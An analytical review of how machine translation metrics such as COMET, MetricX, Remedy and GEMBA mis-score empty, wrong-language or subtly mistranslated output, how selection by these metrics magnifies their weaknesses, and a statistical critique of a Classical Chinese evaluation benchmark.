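In 2025, COMETKiwi-22, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had trouble ranking the weakest Japanese–Chinese models. UvA-MT scored the worst model about as high as the strong systems submitted to WMT, although its output was almost entirely unreadable. UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a language model, Gemma 3 12B, assigns to the candidate's tokens after some calibration. Knowles and colleagues describe the early models' output as nonsensical and repetitive, so the cause may be the same tendency to reward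 repetition that He and colleagues found in BARTScore. If so, replacing BART with a much larger language model did not solve the problem.

### Mixed languages and regional variants

Knowles and colleagues also tested text that switches between languages. For ten English sentences to be translated into German, they compared a second human translation, a mixture of German and Spanish, and a fully Spanish translation. A reader who knows both languages can understand the mixture. The table shows for how many of the ten sentences each metric scored the first text at least as high as the second.

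| Metric | Uses the reference | German vs. mixed | German vs. Spanish | Mixed vs. Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BERTScore | yes | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| xCOMET | yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | yes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| GEMBA-ESA | no | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | no | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| xCOMET-QE | no | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 8 | 4 | 1 |

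COMETKiwi scored the Spanish translation above the German one for six of the ten sentences. Most of the other trained metrics correctly scored the German text highest, but they scored the fully Spanish text above the mixture of the two languages. The metrics seem to give high scores to well-formed sentences that express the source's meaning, whatever language they are in.

Knowles and colleagues call it an open question, dependent on the audience, whether the mixture should score higher, but they find it surprising that a text without any words in the target language should outscore it. The sample is also small, and GEMBA-ESA's perfect result may include ties.

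GEMBA-ESA's success did not carry over to Japanese–Chinese, where it scored a fully English text above a mixture containing Chinese in all five examples. Of the 18 examples for this language pair in the 2025 edition, COMETKiwi-22 and UvA-MT each scored the English text higher in 17 and MetricX-25 in 16, while mr7.2.1 scored the mixture higher in all 18.

COMET-22 and the other reference-based baselines also scored the mixture higher in all 18 examples, but this may have little to do with detecting Chinese. The Chinese parts of the mixture were copied from the reference, so any metric that rewards overlap would have scored it higher. In the English–German test, where the mixture used a different human translation from the reference, COMET-22 scored it at least as high in only three of ten cases.

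Regional spelling is a harder case because both versions are correct. Knowles and colleagues made 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling. COMETKiwi-22 scored the American version higher in nine pairs and the British version higher in nine. Polycand-2, a COMET-based metric, scored the American version higher in 16, which would happen about one time in a hundred if the metric had no bias. Specifying British or American English as the target did not change which version any metric scored higher.

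The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists no new edition of the challenge among the 2026 conference's evaluation papers. The closest entry by title is *QEbreak*, an audit of how metrics treat omitted and added content. WMT planned to include COMET-22 as a baseline again, alongside general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. WMT does not count challenge sets toward the official results, so a metric can rank first and still give empty lines high scores.

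### Simple checks and what they miss

A cutoff on the COMET score would not reliably catch these failures, because the scores of empty and real translations overlap. Scores also vary with the software version. Zouhar and colleagues found that an outdated COMET package scored Online-A's English–German translations at 0.796 instead of 0.837, using the same trained model. Some metrics also produce different scores when run again on the same text. In the 2024 landscape challenge, repeated scores from MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE differed by up to 7.3 percent of the metric's range, so a perturbation test should also score the unedited text twice to measure this noise.

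Zouhar and colleagues recommend fixed rules instead. The first is to give every empty candidate a score of zero before averaging. This rule is easy to apply, but a lone dash or a message refusing to translate would still get an ordinary COMET score. The rule also makes nonsense more attractive relative to an empty output, since an unrelated English–German sentence still scores 0.373. It needs an exception for empty sources, where an empty translation is correct.

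The second rule is to run a language identification program and give zero to any candidate in an unexpected language. This would catch the Ukrainian and Chinese translations in the Russian test if the program recognized them. Knowles and colleagues warn that good language identification is not available for some languages with little data. A correct translation that the program misidentifies loses its entire score. If this happened to 2 percent of good translations, the COMET-22 average would fall by about 0.017, enough to change a comparison between systems.

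A program that assigns one language to each sentence may also accept a translation that is mostly in the right language but partly in another. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes a stricter check for training translation models. The problem is more serious in training, because a model trained on reference-free scores can learn to produce the wrong language if doing so still earns a high reward. The check combines GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages, with MaskLID, which is designed for text that switches between languages. Neither tool would determine whether a Spanish translation uses the vocabulary of Mexico or Spain.

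The third recommendation is to compute BLEU or chrF as well. Both give very low scores to empty candidates and to text in a different script, and an unusually low score can also reveal unrelated sentences. But both need a reference, which isn't always available; WMT distributed its 2026 Czech–Ukrainian data without any. Closely related languages share many words and character sequences, so a translation into the wrong one may still get a moderate score. A good translation worded differently from the reference can also score close to zero on BLEU, so a low score is a reason to read the translation rather than reject it automatically.

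A fluent translation with a wrong number or a missing "not" would pass all three checks, because it is in the right language and has nearly the same words as a correct one.

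## Choosing translations by COMET score and repairing the errors it lets through

A metric that fails to penalize wrong numbers does limited harm if it is only used to score finished translations, because most systems get most numbers right. The weakness matters more when the metric is used to choose which translation the user sees. Developers increasingly use metrics to pick the best of many candidates, filter training data, or reward a model during training.

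### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Most translation systems look for a highly probable output, using beam search or greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples many translations from the model and picks the one most similar to the rest, according to a metric. The other samples stand in for the correct translation, which isn't available during decoding.

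If C is the set of candidates, S the set of texts to compare them with, x the source and u the metric, the chosen translation is

h* = argmax over h in C of (1/|S|) Σₛ u(x, h, s)

where the sum runs over every s in S. Usually C and S contain the same samples, so every candidate takes a turn as the reference. The name comes from an equivalent formula that minimizes the expected loss, or risk.

Suppose a model produces three translations of a German sentence about a bridge that opened in 1970. The similarity scores are invented.

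| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge opened in 1970. | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| B: The bridge was opened in 1980. | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| C: The bridge was open in 1970. | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

B wins because its wording is close to that of the other two, even though they both give the year as 1970 and B does not. If the metric subtracted 0.20 whenever two texts had different years, the averages would be 0.78, 0.75 and 0.77, and A would win.

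### Wrong numbers and names in the chosen translations

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure to find errors that COMET overlooks. They trained one German-to-English model and one English-to-German model, and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction. They then used different metrics to choose from the same samples. One translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band, although most of the samples in such cases had the right number.

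To measure this, a program checked whether the numbers in each translation matched those in the source, and whether people's names matched those in the reference. The table shows F1 scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
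| beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Random samples are often worse than beam search output, so the fairest comparison is between COMET and the string-based metrics, which were applied to the same samples. The program also flagged some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. They found that about 4.5 percent of numbers were wrong in the translations chosen with BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2 percent for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent for the 2021 version, which was trained on MQM ratings.

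Part of the 2021 version's problem is that MBR decoding compares candidates with other samples, while COMET was trained to compare them with human references. When Amrhein and Sennrich used it to choose the sample closest to two human references, its scores for numbers rose to 91.4 and 86.0. The 2020 version's scores hardly changed, so its errors must have another cause.

They then tested the 2020 version by changing one number, name or ordinary noun in a human translation and measuring how far the translation's average score against the 100 samples fell. The edits added, removed or replaced a single character, or replaced the whole word or number. The average drop was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. Using beam search output and real references made all the drops larger, but the drop for nouns was still about five times the drop for numbers. BLEU, by contrast, fell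 more for numbers and names than for nouns.

### Why choosing magnifies the weakness

In DEMETR, COMET scored the correct translation above the one with a wrong number in about 80 percent of pairs, but the two translations in each pair were otherwise identical. Candidates for MBR decoding differ in many other ways. Amrhein and Sennrich found that the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, while replacing one digit in a German–English translation lowered the score by only 0.024. A slightly more conventional choice of words can easily raise a candidate's score by more than a wrong digit lowers it.

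Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate translations have a wrong digit, and that the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a wrong digit lowers the score by 0.024, the top-scoring candidate will have one about 6 percent of the time, so choosing the best of 100 candidates doesn't halve the error rate. If it lowers the score by 0.23, as a change to a noun does, the top-scoring candidate will almost never have one. The errors left after selection are therefore mostly ones that the metric penalizes only slightly.

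The selected translation's score is also likely to be too high. If all 100 candidates were equally good and the metric's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.05 above the true value, because the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations. These errors mostly cancel out over a test set when the metric scores one translation per sentence, but not when it is used to select the translations, because selection favors scores that are too high.

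This weakness barely affects correlation with human ratings because few pairs in a normal test set depend on it. The same is true of missed negations.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

If COMET misses these errors because its training data contain too few of them, adding examples should help. Amrhein and Sennrich made about 61,000 corrupted copies of translations, added them to the 640,000 rated translations, and retrained the 2020 version of COMET. They gave each copy the original's human rating minus a fixed penalty, and tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

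With the largest penalty, the average score drop for a number error rose from 0.037 to 0.393. The average system-level correlation with human ratings changed by only 0.006, which confirms that this correlation barely reflects the weakness.

MBR decoding with the retrained metric produced fewer errors, but the improvement was small considering how much larger the penalties were. The F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German. For both names and numbers, in both directions, either BLEU or chrF++ still did better. Increasing the share of synthetic examples beyond 10 percent didn't help.

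Some of the test edits were missing from the new training data, so the results also give a clue about what COMET had learned. These are the score drops for German–English, again with the largest penalty:

| Edit | Among the new training examples | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| one digit replaced | yes | 0.024 | 0.305 |
| whole number replaced | yes | 0.064 | 0.547 |
| one letter added to a name | yes | 0.054 | 0.412 |
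| whole name replaced | no | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| one letter added to a noun | no | 0.255 | 0.401 |
| whole noun replaced | no | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Before retraining, COMET sensibly penalized replacing a person's name more than misspelling it. After retraining, it penalized the misspelling more. The penalty also spread to misspelled nouns, which were not in the training examples, but not to replaced nouns. COMET seems to have learned to penalize misspelled words more than to check whether a translation names the right person. The English–German results show the same reversal for names.

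The training examples also contain only harmful changes to numbers. None of them pairs equivalent forms such as "15" and "fifteen", so COMET could reduce its training error by penalizing every difference between numbers.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect a deeper cause, namely that the pretrained encoder gives different numbers very similar vectors and that further training can't easily undo this similarity. They tested only COMET, and only on one language pair.

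### Synthetic errors in MetricX

Google's MetricX metrics apply the same remedy to a wider range of errors. For *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model on human ratings and seven kinds of synthetic examples, each labeled with a score on the MQM scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The table shows the accuracy of two versions of the metric, identical except for the synthetic training data, on pairs of good and corrupted translations.

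| Synthetic candidate | Label | Accuracy without synthetic data | Accuracy with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty text | 25 | 51.4 | 94.1 |
| random words | 25 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| fluent but unrelated sentence | 25 | 81.0 | 99.1 |
| translation with a part missing | 5–25 | 68.8 | 96.3 |
| translation repeated in full | 25, but left out of training | 87.6 | 94.4 |
| reference without its final punctuation | 1 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
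| the reference itself | 0 | 76.0 | 79.9 |

The improvements for empty, unrelated and incomplete translations are large, even though each kind of error made up only about one in 5,000 examples in the second stage of training. Agreement with human ratings of individual translations changed by less than one percentage point for every language pair tested.

Juraska and colleagues made the test examples by the same recipes as the training examples, though, so high accuracy shows mainly that the metric learned the recipes. The final training data left out repeated translations, and accuracy on them still rose by about seven points, which is some evidence of more general learning. But adding ordinary human ratings from non-experts, without any synthetic data, raised accuracy on repeated translations to 99.6%.

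In the tests by Knowles and colleagues described earlier, which used different recipes, MetricX-24 gave empty translations middling to high scores, even though its training data labeled them as the worst possible. The two results are compatible because a metric can rank nearly every pair correctly and still score empty texts too high, as COMET-22 did.

The punctuation examples hardly helped. Juraska and colleagues think this is because they made the examples from references and assumed that every reference was perfect. If a reference was poor, the label of 1 was too generous and trained the metric to score a bad translation without a full stop as nearly flawless.

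*MetricX-25* uses a newer language model, Gemma 3, but the same synthetic data. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) also added the source and target language names to the input, partly to help the metric identify when untranslated text is acceptable. They removed the upper limit of 25 on scores because long texts can contain more errors, but the synthetic examples kept their old labels. An empty translation of a long paragraph could therefore have a better label than a real translation with many mistakes. Juraska and colleagues consider the discrepancy small because most of the synthetic examples are single sentences, but it may contribute to the middling scores that MetricX-25 still gives empty translations.

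The seven kinds don't include wrong numbers, wrong names or a missing "not". Developers can add examples of errors they know about, but Amrhein and Sennrich's results suggest that each new kind may need its own examples.

### Learning from preferences instead

Remedy takes a different approach and uses no synthetic errors. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, argue that human ratings are too inconsistent for a metric to predict exactly, and that it should learn which of two translations raters preferred. For a better translation y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ of the same source, training minimizes

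L = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m )

Here r is the metric's score, m is the difference between the two human ratings, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small only when the better translation's score is higher by clearly more than m. Since the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, both can grow without changing the loss, and in practice they did. Tan and Monz therefore added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3, which raised average accuracy by seven points.

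The Remedy paper tests its metric on the ACES challenge set, which covers 146 language pairs. It reports results with a statistic similar to Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. The overall score is a weighted sum with a maximum of about 29.

| Error | BLEU | COMET-22 | MetricX (13B) | Remedy (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| added content | 0.75 | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| omitted content | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
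| mistranslation | −0.23 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| too specific | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| too general | −0.86 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| error that takes real-world knowledge to detect | −0.77 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| wrong language | 0.66 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.31 |
| overall score | −2.8 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 19.9 |

BLEU's strongly negative values mean that the wrong translation often shares more words with the reference than the correct one does. DEMETR has no pairs of this kind, so a good score on ACES is better evidence that a metric responds to meaning. Remedy's training didn't include the corruptions in ACES, so it can't have done well just by memorizing them. However, the mistranslation category combines many kinds of error, and a value of 0.71 still means that about one pair in seven is ranked wrongly.

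It is less clear that learning from preferences caused the improvement. Remedy has 9 billion parameters and COMET-22 has about half a billion, and a 2-billion-parameter Remedy model scored only 17.7. When Tan and Monz trained Remedy on the same small encoder as COMET-22, it agreed better with human ratings, but by only 0.9 points for individual translations. The MetricX result doesn't show whether synthetic data help, because Tan and Monz don't specify which version they tested.

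### Systems tuned to the metrics that grade them

Better metrics could make selection safer, but so far human raters have often not seen the benefits that metric scores indicate. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used several metrics to choose among them. They also tested taking the candidate with the highest score from a reference-free metric. Professional-style MQM ratings for 400 text segments in each of six language pairs showed no general improvement over greedy decoding when the choice was based on a single metric. Some of the chosen translations were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics had scored them significantly better.

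Accuracy fell in most language pairs, while fluency often improved in pairs with plenty of training data. In Chinese–English user reviews, choosing translations by MetricX-23 score reduced the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says an order hasn't shipped yet, but the translation chosen using MetricX and xCOMET says the item isn't in stock.

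Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that modern language models are already fluent without it. They got better results by ranking the candidates with many metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank. The best combination included both neural and string-based metrics, and raters significantly preferred its choices to those of greedy decoding. This probably works because metrics have different weaknesses, so a candidate that scores well only because of one metric's weakness ranks lower on the others.

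Grading translations with a different metric from the one that selected them is a common precaution, but it isn't enough if the two metrics are related. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) used metrics to choose from 20 English–Chinese candidate translations per sentence. The table shows the average scores of the chosen translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method of choosing | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
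|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

Translations chosen with COMET-22 or BLEURT scored highest on the metric used to choose them. Scores also rose on COMETKiwi, which is closely related to COMET-22, but fell clearly on chrF. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can be worded differently from the reference. But a system that used COMET this way came first in every language pair in WMT's 2024 automatic rankings, though human raters did not rank it first.

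Pombal and colleagues compared that system with its competitors and found that xCOMET and MetricX agreed with the raters no better than COMET did. chrF did far worse, so going back to a string-based metric isn't a solution either. They tried to correct COMET's scores with a model that predicts them from other metrics, trained on translations that COMET had not influenced. Average agreement with human raters rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and from 0.678 to 0.685 in comparisons with other strong systems.

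*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports a similar reversal. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters, who ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. The one automatic ranking it didn't lead was English–Bhojpuri, for which the organizers used only chrF++ (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). It came 21st out of 35 there. One would expect this from a system tuned to neural metrics, but Shy-hunyuan-MT may also just be weaker in Bhojpuri, a language with little training data.

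For most other languages, the organizers combined three trained metrics with two LLM judges. In English–Egyptian Arabic, xCOMET gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and Gemini 0.267, while GPT-4.1 gave Gemini the higher score, 84.5 to 75.0. GPT-4.1 was closer to the overall human result, but it may not stay independent of the systems it scores, because some WMT25 participants had already used the same judging method to reward their models during training.

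## Errors and acceptable variants in translations from Classical Chinese

Most of the test sets described so far contain only harmful edits. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, tested newer metrics on both harmful and harmless edits. Classical Chinese leaves out subjects and objects that readers can infer, doesn't mark tense, and uses many characters whose meanings have since changed. A language model can misread a passage and still write fluent English, and many readers of the translation can't check it against the source.

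### Eleven kinds of edit

Three experts reviewed several language models' translations of 150 difficult passages. From the mistakes they found, the researchers defined eight types of error that could mislead a scholar and three variations that a scholar would accept.

The source texts come from the Chinese Text Project, an online library, and the reference translations are by the 19th-century scholar James Legge. GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidate translations, which the researchers edited with fixed rules, with GPT-4o-mini, or with both. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs that both annotators accepted.

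| Edit | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Errors* | | |
| output in modern Chinese | the whole candidate is in Chinese | 121 |
| missing object | "persuade the state of Lu to remain neutral" → "persuade to remain neutral" | 82 |
| missing subject | "Zi Lu then said" → "Then said" | 87 |
| wrong word | "crow" → "pigeon" | 96 |
| wrong pronoun | "He might occupy" → "I might occupy" | 126 |
| wrong tense | "I am not known" → "I was not known" | 120 |
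| wrong title | "duke" → "king" | 127 |
| modern sense of a character | "looking very serious" → "looking very colorful" | 64 |
| *Acceptable variations* | | |
| name without its space | "Zhong Yong" → "ZhongYong" | 88 |
| name with Chinese characters added | "Zi Lu" → "Zi Lu (子路)" | 86 |
| sentence divided or phrased differently | "He, having grown old, still regrets" → "Having grown old, he still regrets" | 91 |

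The "wrong word" type covers more than word choice, because GPT-4o-mini was prompted for any plausible inaccuracy. The prompt's example was changing a reign of thirty years to three.

Two co-authors who know both modern and Classical Chinese checked whether each of 1,620 edited translations contained the intended change and no other. Both accepted 67 percent of the translations and both rejected 17 percent, so they agreed on 84 percent. Quinjica and colleagues report the 67 percent as the agreement rate, but their Cohen's kappa of 0.58, which corrects for chance, fits the higher figure. Given how often each annotator accepted an edit, they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time by chance, and (0.843 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) is 0.58.

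The stated size of the benchmark, 1,031 error pairs and 334 acceptable pairs, has a similar problem. It includes 208 error pairs and 69 acceptable pairs that both annotators rejected, which leaves 823 and 265 that both accepted. The main analysis probably used only the accepted pairs, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, and the published ones closely follow the accepted counts. For example, COMET's standard error is largest for modern senses, the type with the fewest accepted pairs. If the rejected pairs were counted, that type would have the second most pairs.

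### Unrelated and shuffled translations

The researchers tested BLEU, chrF, COMET-22, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET that also marks the errors it finds (*xCOMET*, 2023). They also tested GEMBA with GPT-5-mini as its language model. GEMBA-DA prompts the model for an overall score, and GEMBA-MQM prompts it for a list of errors.

Several of these metrics ran in more than one version, comparing the translation with the source, the reference or both. A single MetricX-24 model can do all three because Juraska and colleagues trained it on a mix of all three kinds of input, partly so that it would learn to rely less on poor references.

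As a first check, the researchers compared each original candidate with an unrelated translation and with a shuffled copy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the original scored higher.

| Metric | Compares the candidate with | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | source and reference | 92.2 | 99.7 |
| xCOMET | source and reference | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| MetricX-24 | source and reference | 96.1 | 100.0 |
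| GEMBA-DA | source | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GEMBA-MQM | source | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| chrF | reference | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| BLEU | reference | 79.8 | 57.8 |

Quinjica and colleagues conclude that all the metrics consistently prefer the original, which overstates how well BLEU did. In DEMETR, BLEU ranked every shuffled sentence below its original, but here the original candidate probably shares few word sequences with Legge's 19th-century English, so shuffling it can lower the BLEU score only slightly.

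These are the only accuracies in the study. For the eleven finer edits, it reports estimates from a statistical model instead.

### The mixed-effects model

For each pair, the researchers subtract the edited candidate's score from the original's, as in a paired test, so a positive difference is a drop. They then z-score the differences within each metric, which puts metrics with different scales on a common one. Finally, they fit a linear mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

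δ* = μ(metric, edit) + b(passage) + ε

Here δ* is the standardized drop, μ is the average drop for one metric and one type of edit, b is the passage's tendency to produce large or small drops, and ε is the unexplained remainder. In a six-word passage, for example, one wrong word is a large part of the text, so every edit may lower the score more than usual. Without b, a type of edit that occurred mainly in short passages would look more serious than it is, and several edits of one passage would count as independent evidence.

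The μ values are "fixed effects", which the model estimates separately. The b values are "random effects", which it treats as draws from a normal distribution around zero. If a passage has only one or two pairs, the model pulls its b toward zero, because an estimate from so few pairs could easily be wrong.

Quinjica and colleagues could have used DEMETR's sensitivity ratio instead, but they found empty candidates unreliable as a baseline for these texts. They give no figures, but the earlier results for empty lines in COMET and MetricX-24 support this finding. If an empty candidate scores nearly as well as a real one, the ratio's denominator is close to zero.

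### What the estimates seem to show

The table gives the estimates for four metrics. Here, MetricX-24 is given only the reference, GEMBA-DA only the source, and COMET and xCOMET both.

| Edit | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output in modern Chinese | 2.08 | 0.97 | −1.52 | 1.23 |
| missing object | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| missing subject | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
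| wrong pronoun | 0.04 | −0.04 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| wrong word | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| modern sense | −0.29 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| wrong title | −0.50 | −0.21 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.49 |
| *name with characters added* | −0.49 | −0.63 | −0.24 | −0.69 |
| *name without its space* | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.65 |
| *sentence divided differently* | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.78 |

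Lower MetricX scores are better, so the sign of its score differences has to be reversed. Quinjica and colleagues don't mention doing this, but they almost certainly did, because otherwise their results would mean that MetricX-24 penalizes a differently divided sentence far more than a wrong pronoun.

They interpret a significantly positive estimate as a penalty and a significantly negative one as the absence of a penalty. By this reading, COMET, xCOMET and MetricX-24 detect missing subjects and objects, while GEMBA, chrF and BLEU score the incomplete text higher than the original. No metric reliably detects wrong tenses or titles, and only the reference-only version of MetricX-24 detects modern senses. Nearly all the metrics do not penalize the three acceptable variations. MetricX-24 performs best overall, although it does not detect the output in modern Chinese.

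### What zero means

This interpretation holds only if an estimate of zero means no change in score. But z-scoring normally subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation. If the researchers did this, zero is the metric's average drop over all the edits. A negative estimate then means that the drop was smaller than average, so the score may still have fallen.

Quinjica and colleagues don't state whether they subtracted the mean from the differences, but we can tell from their numbers that they did. COMET's eleven estimates average 0.001 when weighted by their numbers of accepted pairs (1,088 in total), and eight other metrics and versions also average within 0.005 of zero. So many averages this close to zero would be very unlikely if the mean had not been subtracted.

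chrF confirms this in a different way. Adding Chinese characters to a name puts characters into the candidate that an English reference almost never contains, so chrF's precision falls and its recall can't rise. The score must drop, yet chrF's estimate for this edit is −0.35, which Quinjica and colleagues count as tolerance.

Much of the reported tolerance comes from centering. Suppose a metric falls by 0.10 for every error and by 0.05 for every acceptable variation. With 823 errors and 265 variations, its average drop is 0.088. The drop for an error is 0.012 above that average and the drop for a variation is 0.038 below it, so the metric would appear to tolerate variations even though it penalizes them half as much as errors.

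The output in modern Chinese further distorts the results because it affects some metrics so strongly. It accounts for nearly half the variance in COMET's differences and raises COMET's average drop. Without those 121 pairs, COMET's remaining estimates average −0.26. Wrong words, at −0.17, would then be above average, and COMET would be counted as detecting them instead of missing them, even though its scores would be the same.

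MetricX-24 has the opposite distortion. Its very low estimate for Chinese output makes its other estimates look better by comparison. Without the Chinese-output pairs, the reference-only version's other estimates average 0.19, so the 0.24 for modern senses would hardly stand out. The claim that only this version detects modern senses is therefore weak.

### Comparing errors with acceptable variations

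We can still compare errors with acceptable variations within each metric, because the same mean was subtracted from both estimates and cancels out in their difference. In the next table, we subtract the average estimate for the three acceptable variations, weighted by their number of pairs, from each error's estimate. The unit is the standard deviation of that metric's differences.

| Error | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA-DA |
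|---|---|---|---|---|
| output in modern Chinese | 2.64 | 1.41 | −1.24 | 1.94 |
| missing object | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| missing subject | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| wrong pronoun | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| wrong word | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| modern sense | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| wrong title | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| wrong tense | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

On average, all four metrics penalize every type of error more than the acceptable variations, with one exception. GEMBA-DA penalizes missing subjects and objects by over half a standard deviation more than the variations, which contradicts its supposed failure on these errors. The published numbers contain no evidence that it scores the incomplete text above the original.

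The finding that the metrics are weak on tenses and titles still partly holds. Tenses and titles have the two smallest differences for COMET, MetricX-24 and GEMBA-DA. COMET's difference of 0.07 for titles is about as large as its standard error, so COMET may not distinguish changing a duke's title to king from a harmless change to a name. GEMBA-DA's difference of 0.51 for titles is about six times its standard error, so the claim that no metric detects wrong titles is too strong.

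A small penalty for changing the tense may also be partly fair. Classical Chinese doesn't mark tense, so the original candidate's tense is an inference. "I am not concerned that I was not known" is a slightly different claim from the original, but it is readable and close in meaning.

chrF makes almost no distinction between harmful and harmless edits. Its estimate is −0.36 for both wrong words and names without a space, and −0.33 for wrong titles. BLEU even penalizes a missing space in a name more than any error except output in Chinese. Removing the space turns two words that may match the reference into one that doesn't.

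GEMBA-DA has a larger difference than MetricX-24 for five of the eight errors, so the table doesn't support ranking MetricX-24 first. Comparisons between metrics are only rough, though, because the outliers enlarge some standard deviations more than others. Leaving out the Chinese output before standardizing would increase all of COMET's other differences.

Without the raw differences, we also can't tell whether the acceptable variations lowered the scores at all, or how often a metric preferred the damaged text. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would have answered the first question, because zero would still have meant no change. Reporting accuracy for each type of edit would have answered the second.

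### Broken grammar and changed meaning

Some of the errors also damage the English. "Persuade to remain neutral" and "Then said to the family" are incomplete, so a metric can penalize them without using the source. Mistranslating "duke" as "king", however, leaves a well-formed sentence. COMET's scores follow this pattern closely, with the largest differences for Chinese output, followed by missing objects and subjects.

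Quinjica and colleagues suggest that MetricX-24's synthetic training examples helped it detect missing content. That is plausible, but most of those examples lacked whole sentences or endings rather than just the subject of a sentence.

MetricX-24's strongest result, on wrong pronouns, is harder to interpret. Its estimate is 1.06 with only the source and 1.15 with only the reference. The metric might have used the source to identify the speaker, but it might also have penalized odd English, such as "There is Yung! I might occupy the place of a prince". Fixed rules made many of these substitutions, and any that changed "he says" to "I says" also introduced a grammatical error. The annotators should have rejected such cases, but they accepted 93 percent of the pronoun edits.

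GEMBA-DA, by contrast, penalizes a wrong word more than twice as much as a missing subject or object, even though a wrong word usually leaves the grammar intact. This is some of the study's better evidence that an evaluator responds to meaning, especially because GEMBA-DA had no reference translation to compare wording with.

### Output in modern Chinese

The exception in the table is a real failure, not an artifact of centering. All three versions of MetricX-24 lowered their scores less for a candidate entirely in Chinese than for any of the acceptable variations. They may even have scored the Chinese text above the English, but we can't confirm this from the centered estimates.

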